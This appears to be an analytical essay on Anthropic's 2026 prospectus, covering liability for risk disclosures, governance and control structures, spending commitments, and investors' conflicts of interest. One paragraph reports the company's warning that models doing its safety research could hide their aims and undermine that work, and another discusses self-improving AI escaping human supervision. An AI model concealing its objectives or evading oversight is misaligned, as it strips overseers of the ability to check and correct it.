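Amodei addressed his calls for a slowdown to governments, rivals and the public. Anthropic also had to describe itself to potential shareholders in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Parekh counted 94 pages of risk factors, the dangers a company must disclose to investors, among the document's 335 pages.

### What liability adds to a warning

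Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue the company if its prospectus contained a significant falsehood or was misleading because it left out important facts. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A buyer who paid Anthropic's offering price of $83 and sued when the share was worth $50 could claim up to $33 a share, unless Anthropic showed that something else had caused the fall. The offering eventually covered 1.127 billion shares, so if every buyer won such a claim, the total would be about $37 billion. By comparison, California can fine Anthropic at most $1 million for each violation of the company's own safety framework.

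The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss until it had to do so in a prospectus. The prospectus is a good reason to trust Anthropic's statements of fact, but a weaker reason to be impressed by its warnings. Shareholders can sue a company that told them too little about a danger, but they have almost nothing to sue over if its warnings were too gloomy. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of, and naming a danger does not oblige the company to prevent it. An insincere company with good lawyers would write much the same risk factors as a sincere one.

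Statements about the past and present are better evidence. A court may find a warning misleading if it says attackers "could" get past a company's defences when they already have, so the company has a strong reason to admit what has already gone wrong. Opinions carry less legal risk. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a company that writes "we believe" is not liable merely because it was mistaken, but it may be liable if it did not hold the belief or hid facts that undercut it.

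### Catastrophic risk

Anthropic's SEC filing says concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares*, 2026). That wording would be accurate even if only one person at the company were worried. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The statement to investors is compatible with his estimate but much weaker.

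In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". The company described the benefits much more directly: "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector". Amodei gave his estimate of the risk publicly, so buyers could hardly accuse Anthropic of hiding it, but someone who read only the prospectus would think he was less worried than he is.

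Anthropic was more forthright about its own models. It told investors that the most capable ones had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also admitted that people had got around its safeguards. The statement about weapons was firmer than what Anthropic had said publicly in February, when it dropped its promise to pause and called its biology test results ambiguous.

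Nolan also quotes Anthropic's warning about its own research. The company's models increasingly do its safety research, and a model with hidden aims could undermine that work. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The company also warned that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. These examples suggest that Anthropic was not trying only to reassure buyers, though its lawyers might have insisted on including them.

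SpaceX, which went public in June, had warned its investors about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. That warning was far narrower than Anthropic's but more revealing in one respect, because SpaceX had chosen to sell these features and could have switched them off. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk concerned advanced AI in general, whoever built it. Outsiders can't yet compare OpenAI's disclosures because it has filed only confidentially. Parekh expects it to list next year.

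### Slowing down and closing the loop

Anthropic told investors much the same about slowing down as it had told the public. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but the rest of Amodei's plan for pacing AI had to apply across the industry. Amodei took the same position in his September essay.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay its own training and releases, going further than it had told investors it would. Buyers might reasonably ask when it had decided to do this, since a plan to postpone the next model would have mattered to anyone valuing the company. But the shares rose on the news, so few buyers could show that they had lost money by not knowing about the plan sooner.

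The difference is greater on AI that helps build its successors. In June Anthropic described "closing the loop", the stage at which Claude could continuously improve itself, as a future possibility and dated it "20XX?". It wrote that this was not inevitable and might make humans more likely to lose control of AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting closing the loop as Anthropic's core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

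Anthropic could believe both that self-improving AI is dangerous for everyone and that any company whose rivals are building it must build it too, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the prospectus describes self-improvement as an aim, while the June article mostly described it as a danger. A law that delayed self-improvement would therefore restrict what Anthropic told its shareholders they were paying for. Amodei proposed such a law anyway in November, after the company had sold the shares, which is some evidence that he means it. The law would also delay his rivals, so Anthropic would not necessarily fall behind.

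In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that its next models might soon reach the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for AI dramatically accelerating progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology report. It judged that none of its existing models had crossed that threshold. It also disclosed that it had previously noticed a large increase in the speed of its research only after it had happened. The company said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, and was considering a change to the RSP to keep humans in control.

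The admission about the missed acceleration is among the most useful statements in the filings. It was embarrassing and concerned something that had already happened, and it weakens the case for safety rules that apply only once a company notices a danger. A fixed waiting period for every new model, like the one Amodei later proposed, would apply whether or not anyone had noticed a danger. The forecast is weaker evidence because, as IT之家 points out, sceptics may also see a prospectus as advertising, and few claims would attract investors more than being close to self-improving AI.

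Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by describing them as dangerously good. If talk of extinction sold shares, Anthropic should have emphasized it in the prospectus, but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played it down. The accusation better fits the passages on self-improvement, because they describe both a danger and a commercial advantage.

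### Safety, revenue and politics

Anthropic did not promise investors that safety would come before revenue. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty does not put any of the three first, so directors who accepted a small risk to the public for a large profit could say that they had weighed both.

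Amodei's public claim that Anthropic often makes sacrifices for its mission goes further than the company's prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated its willingness to make them in the prospectus because it wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Its legal duty is compatible with either account, so its conduct is the only real evidence of how willing it is.

Anthropic was more consistent about the political consequences of its positions. It warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. It had told a judge much the same in the spring.

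Anthropic also warned that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Subscribers had already used such statements against it in September, and Public Citizen and other nonprofits did the same 17 days after the filing. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic treats every harm as a possible risk to itself. By his count, the filing mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions that people lose skills when they depend on it. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform buyers, so the omission doesn't breach securities law, but a company with a public purpose could easily publish such a statement as well.

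### The money raised and owed

Anthropic priced the offering on 18 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic announced that the banks managing the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). That raised the total to about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic before fees and the rest to existing shareholders (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi*, 2026).

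Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, most of them its suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that. Parekh puts the computing commitments in the October filing at about $800 billion, including about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips through Broadcom and about $115 billion with Google Cloud. Zinner puts all commitments in the final version at roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion in a year, less than the amount due.

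These contracts make it harder for Anthropic to slow its growth. The new money would cover the first year's bills with about $46 billion left over, so the company could afford a short delay to its next model. A long delay would be much harder to finance, particularly if rivals took its customers. Anthropic could reduce some of the bills by ending contracts such as its deal with SpaceX, which requires 90 days' notice, but it would lose the computing power they provide.

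### Who controls Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. It holds a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement keeps the trustees from having any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. The trustees choose their own successors. According to Zinner, the trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of the four seats needs additional approval, so its majority may depend on a seat it can't fill alone.

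Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three of the directors. Investors who bought ordinary Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold non-voting shares.

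If the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It expires if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. New shares can't dilute it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) sees a case for this arrangement because it could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. The arrangement also leaves a few people with great power over a technology they themselves call dangerous.

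The trust has a board majority, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Anthropic planned to issue its employees a special Class E share with voting rights only on limited matters, so the founders and employees would probably have to do so by changing the trust's powers instead of voting on a particular model.

Critics had found a similar weakness in the earlier arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called this a "kill switch" for investors, in an article about a paper that still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff now have a similar power. They may care more about safety than outside investors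 do, but many of them also own a lot of stock.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Of the four sitting trustees, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one studies physics at Harvard. They are distinguished and presumably hard to intimidate, but none made a career in AI safety. In a dispute about whether a model was safe, they would depend heavily on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic.

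### An unsafe but profitable release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would earn $1 billion a month, and its researchers think the safeguards are too weak, but Amodei wants to release it anyway. Under the RSP, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and the board oversees them. If the four directors the trust elected voted against the release, they would outvote the other three.

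If those four directors approved the release, the trust could replace them with directors who would withdraw the model. It could not cancel the release directly, because Anthropic gives it no authority over strategy or daily management. Replacing directors also takes time, and the trustees would first have to find out that something was wrong. Even if they replaced the directors, the founders and employees might still be able to overrule them.

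| Who | Could they stop the release? | Could they sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Yes, by majority vote | It could act for the company, but would have approved the release |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only by replacing its directors | Probably not over the balancing duty, since its share has no market value |
| Employees | Not by voting on the model, but they could refuse to work on it or report a breach | Over retaliation, in some cases |
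| Shareholders | No | Yes, if they own enough shares or the prospectus misled them |
| People the model harmed | No | Yes, for their own injuries |
| California | Not under its frontier AI law | It could seek a fine if Anthropic broke its published framework |
| US government | Possibly, as when an order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June | Yes, if Anthropic deceived investors or consumers |

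Delaware law limits who may enforce the duty to balance profit with the public interest. In a listed company, shareholders need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so a pension fund could easily qualify. But it might have little reason to sue, because the release was profitable. People who were harmed but own no shares can't enforce the duty, although it requires directors to consider them.

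A shareholder who did sue would probably lose if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess such decisions. A securities claim would also be difficult because Anthropic had already told buyers that its safeguards were incomplete and might fail. Its lawyers would have wanted that disclosure for this reason. The buyers would have a stronger case if Anthropic had said in the prospectus that the model was safe while knowing about the researchers' doubts.

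### The founders' pledges

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, according to Lichtenberg. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so the pledges total about $16 billion per founder and $112 billion altogether. If the founders keep their pledges, each will gain much less from the AI race than their shareholding suggests, though they would still have about $4 billion each.

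A public pledge like this is not normally legally binding. A charity can sometimes enforce a promise if it has a contract or spent money because it relied on the gift, but "I will give away 80%" doesn't name a charity that could sue. Unless the founders have signed something stronger, they would mainly risk their reputations by changing their minds.

The Class F share makes the pledges easier to keep. Founders who give away stock usually lose votes with it, which is a common excuse for postponing large gifts. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder with this share could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Critics may see this as a way for the founders to look selfless while keeping power.

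Anthropic has already made one transfer, of 846.8 million non-voting shares, to its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at $83 each. Because the fund holds Anthropic stock, it also becomes richer if Anthropic wins the AI race.

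## Investors with stakes in what they criticise

Like Anthropic's founders, outside investors criticise the AI race and grow richer from it, though they disagree among themselves about what is wrong. Some think AI companies are endangering everybody. Others think the warnings are exaggerated or self-serving, and worry more about the regulation those warnings might lead to.

### Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

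Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, has feared AI since 2009. He later put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, and was an early backer and board member of DeepMind. In 2021, Anthropic announced that he had led its first large funding round. The round raised $124 million in total, but Tallinn's share is not public.

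Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A startup funded by a worried investor doesn't need money from one who would push it to grow as fast as possible, and its founders have at least one shareholder who prefers safety if they later have to choose between safety and revenue. Even then, Tallinn had doubts about what he called "proliferation", because a careful new company was also a new competitor.

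By spring 2023 Jaan Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded would not sign its letter calling for a six-month pause. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the company did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. (It had relaxed that policy by July 2026, when it endorsed its employees' petition.) Tallinn still thought Anthropic far more careful than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was not sure anyone should be building such models.

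Tallinn has since become more alarmed. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that in December he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans did not keep AI under control. He said AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". He would let people keep using existing models during a moratorium. He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

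Few shareholders praise a government for blocking their own company's product. Under the moratorium, Anthropic could keep selling Claude and save the cost of training its successors. But investors who value the company at well over $1 trillion presumably expect much better models, so a halt would probably reduce the value of Tallinn's shares. His statement is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a call for rivals to be careful, though it will cost him little unless a government acts on it.

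Tallinn describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He reasons that his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his AI shares are worth the most.

They have gained a lot. Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes it could convert into shares, in some cases at about $2.09 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about 40 times as much. Tallinn invested earlier and presumably paid less, so each $1 million he invested and kept in the company should have grown to at least $40 million.

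His use of the gains is less clear. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives away part of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says those figures leave out about half of his giving. But he could not easily sell Anthropic shares before the company listed in November 2026, so much of this money probably came from other assets. He admits that investing first and donating later works badly if the catastrophe comes soon. Someone who expects extinction within a few years has a strong reason to sell and donate quickly, but no public evidence yet shows whether he has started.

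### Did Tallinn's money displace anything?

The displacement argument holds only if Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere on worse terms, and if Tallinn gained some influence by supplying it.

Tallinn believes Anthropic could easily have raised the same amount without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He thinks its founders chose investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, his investment probably did keep out investors who were less patient for profit. He also has a motive to believe this account, since it would mean that his investment did little to speed up the race.

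A venture capitalist kept out of Anthropic can still invest in other AI companies, however. Suppose a venture capitalist has set aside $100 million for AI laboratories, and Anthropic needs $100 million. If Tallinn stays out, the venture capitalist funds Anthropic, and the industry receives $100 million. If Tallinn funds Anthropic instead, the venture capitalist can back a competitor, and the industry receives $200 million. Anthropic then has a more careful shareholder, but Tallinn's investment would have to make Anthropic, or the companies that copy it, safer by enough to outweigh the risk from the extra $100 million.

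Meeting one of the argument's two conditions also makes the other harder to meet. The easier it was for Anthropic to raise money elsewhere, the less harm Tallinn did by investing, but the less he could demand in return, because the founders could turn to another investor.

Tallinn did get someone he trusted onto Anthropic's board. Instead of taking a seat himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher, who served until 2024. Outsiders don't know what Muehlhauser changed. Tallinn could not persuade the company to sign the pause letter, and any leverage his money gave him soon disappeared. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and that entire first round was less than 0.1% of the total. Since the listing, the founders' controlling share has prevented any outside investor from outvoting them on general matters.

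By investing, Tallinn also signalled that he approved of Anthropic. He says this risk made him hesitate, and concedes that the names of investors known to worry about AI may have helped the company recruit. The cryptographer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly because he feared that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour. His refusal proved extremely expensive once the shares rose in value, though he could not have known that they would.

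Tallinn says he has tried to imagine a world in which he declined to invest, and it does not seem obviously better to him. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than his original one. His donations now defend the investment better than displacement does. This defence holds if the grants reduce the danger by more than his investment added to it, whether or not he has any influence over Anthropic.

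### Andreessen and Huang on AI warnings

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks people like Tallinn are badly wrong. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he described fear of AI as a moral panic and called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He also used the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which his bootleggers were AI executives who wanted regulation to protect them from startups and open-source competitors.

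Andreessen has a financial interest on the other side. His firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French open-weight developer Mistral, and in many startups that build products on AI models. It announces many of its investments but does not have to publish how much of each company it owns.

He has pushed hardest for federal preemption of state AI laws. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," he wrote in November 2025, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. The next month President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Andreessen Horowitz, which also helped fund Leading the Future, had lobbied for the order for months, along with OpenAI and Google.

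Andreessen's investments don't change the fact that a company with ten employees would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by then, mostly about deepfakes and transparency, and some of them must affect small companies. But the strictest duties in California's SB 53 fall only on large developers. Removing that law would help OpenAI far more than a startup, and Andreessen's firm would gain whichever of them benefited.

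In June 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of presenting AI as so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Five months later Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia also agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed, though the two sums may overlap.

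Huang's position is consistent. He can disagree with Amodei about the danger and still think he knows how to run a business, and Nvidia can't use non-voting shares to change what Anthropic says. The investment is also small compared with Nvidia's interest in selling chips. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House* (*The New York Times*, 2025) reports analysts' estimate that a single agreement to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion, 20 times what it agreed to invest when Anthropic listed.

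Huang's interests and Amodei's views conflict most directly over export controls on chips. Amodei wants stricter controls, whereas Huang argues that they push Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own. If officials take Amodei's warnings seriously, Nvidia may lose sales in China.

Nvidia probably gains if investors take the warnings seriously. Peck (2026) found in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that talk of catastrophe was "surprisingly bullish". If such talk attracts more money to AI companies, they can buy more chips. Huang therefore has little reason to object to the warnings themselves, which hurt his business only when they lead to rules on what Nvidia may sell.

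### David Sacks's investments and waivers

Sacks had both investments and government power. He advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency while still working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. By July 2026 he had left the AI and cryptocurrency post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

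David Sacks has repeatedly described warnings about AI as exaggerated or self-interested. He accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, and in July 2026 he said it "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). In September he said of the fear that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

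US law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. Sacks received two waivers in March 2025. According to the waivers, he had sold, or was selling, most of his cryptocurrency and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, held directly or through Craft. At least 449 were in companies with AI ties. His filings listed only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 companies had "AI" in their names.

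The White House said Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict of interest. This could be true even though he kept hundreds of investments. If he sold stakes worth $99 million and kept 449 others worth $1 million in total, he would have sold 99% by value. The White House may also have excluded companies it classed as software from the calculation. Outsiders can't check because his public filings don't give the value of what he kept or the dates he sold the rest.

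Sacks has a serious defence. He was unpaid, gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, and says the job has "cost me a lot of money". His spokeswoman said the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI investment he should sell, and he says the office approved his waivers. But Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" designed to let him profit from his position.

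Several policies that Sacks supported could have made his remaining investments more valuable. He advocated the order against state AI laws and negotiated the chip deal with the UAE, though his spokeswoman said none of his holdings benefited from the deal. His defence of open Chinese models would help startups that use them. He cited the coding company Cursor, which had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Craft has invested in Replit, another AI coding startup, which could also save money by using such models. Sacks is right that American companies rely on these models, so his argument deserves an answer whatever he owns.

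A bailout would be a better test, because his free-market principles would conflict with his financial interests. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that other companies would replace any laboratory that failed. Weeks later he wrote that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards". He had been one of the loudest advocates of a government rescue when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Nobody will know which view he would act on unless a large AI company gets into trouble.

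### Gulf money in Anthropic

Anthropic turned down Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. Then, in July 2025, Amodei told employees on Slack that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote.

The message leaked to Wired. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) quotes Amodei admitting that the investment would benefit "dictators" and could give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. He thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". He argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive and would gain "a very large benefit" from it.

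| Funding round | Total raised | Gulf state funds that took part |
|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | QIA and MGX of Abu Dhabi |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | QIA and MGX of Abu Dhabi |

Darasha reported QIA's investments for the business site Zawya, and The Intercept reported MGX's. Neither report said how much either fund invested. At Anthropic's Series H valuation of $965 billion, $1 billion would have bought about 0.1% of the company. Earlier, in 2024, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

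MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. The Intercept cites reports and research linking him to the surveillance of dissidents. Yet in May 2026, the month of MGX's second investment, Anthropic published a policy paper saying that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Anthropic did not mention MGX in the paper. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who broadly agrees with Anthropic about chip controls, told The Intercept that the investment made the company's arguments against authoritarianism look cynical.

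Anthropic can answer that its argument is about who controls powerful AI, not who earns money from it. A small shareholder receives neither chips nor model weights, and has little say in the company. Refusing the money might not have hurt Abu Dhabi much. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026), so it could have invested more in those rivals instead. But Abu Dhabi can spend its profits from the investment on chips. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that staff at MGX and its partner G42 could use Claude, though the records don't show what staff used it for.

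Amodei's candour matters because he did not pretend that the money was clean, and he named the harms he expected, which outsiders can now check. It is also hard to accuse him of deceiving himself. But he was being candid with his employees, and the public found out only because somebody leaked the message. In it he dismissed the likely accusations of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" caused by "very stupid" commentators. If Anthropic had explained the exception in its policy paper, readers could have considered it when weighing the company's warnings about authoritarian governments. Candour also does not reduce the harms, since Abu Dhabi earns the same return however uneasy Amodei felt.

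His main justification has also weakened. When he wrote the message, Anthropic's most recent valuation was $61.5 billion, and it was competing with richer companies. By Series H it was valued at almost 16 times as much, and its backers included Blackstone, Fidelity and Singapore's two state investment companies. Mowshowitz calculates that in October it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Anthropic could reply that it had promised to spend far more than that on computing. Even so, it could probably have left MGX out of the last round without falling behind.

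A shareholder's "soft power" is harder to check. In its paper, Anthropic criticised China for using AI to repress dissidents but did not discuss similar conduct by the UAE. Fear of offending a shareholder would explain the omission, but so would the paper's focus on China.

### What ownership records leave out

Outsiders can see large stakes in AI companies much more easily than small or indirect ones.

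| Record | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Directors' and executives' holdings, and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares | Most smaller investors, unless they are selling shares in the offering |
| US official's ethics filings | The companies an official has invested in | In Sacks's case, the value of what he kept and when he sold the rest |
| Public fund's filings | The fund's holding and its estimated value | Other investors in any vehicle through which it holds the shares |
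| Private or state fund's announcement | That the fund invested | Usually the amount and the terms |

Even the size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic was uncertain until Anthropic filed to go public. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from the investment in the first quarter of 2026 but did not disclose its percentage. Fortune (2026) cited estimates in the "mid-to-high teens". Anthropic then told investors that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing, or 23.8% if it exchanged all its remaining notes for shares, according to Technopolis News. The final figure was slightly lower.

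Investors' announcements can also be incomplete. GIC (2026), one of Singapore's state investors, named MGX but not QIA in its list of significant Series H investors.

Indirect holdings are the hardest to trace. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a fund that had $134 million in Anthropic, about 18% of the fund's assets. It held the stake through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold a particular investment. Anthropic's share register would normally list only the vehicle. A politician, campaigner or commentator who had invested in such a vehicle could profit from Anthropic's success without appearing in any of Anthropic's public filings.

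Investors who comment on AI could solve most of this problem by disclosing their holdings. Financial commentators often say whether they own the shares they discuss, and Tallinn, Andreessen and Sacks could do the same, with rough values and dates of sale. Disclosure would have very little downside for investors unless their holdings conflict with what they say in public.
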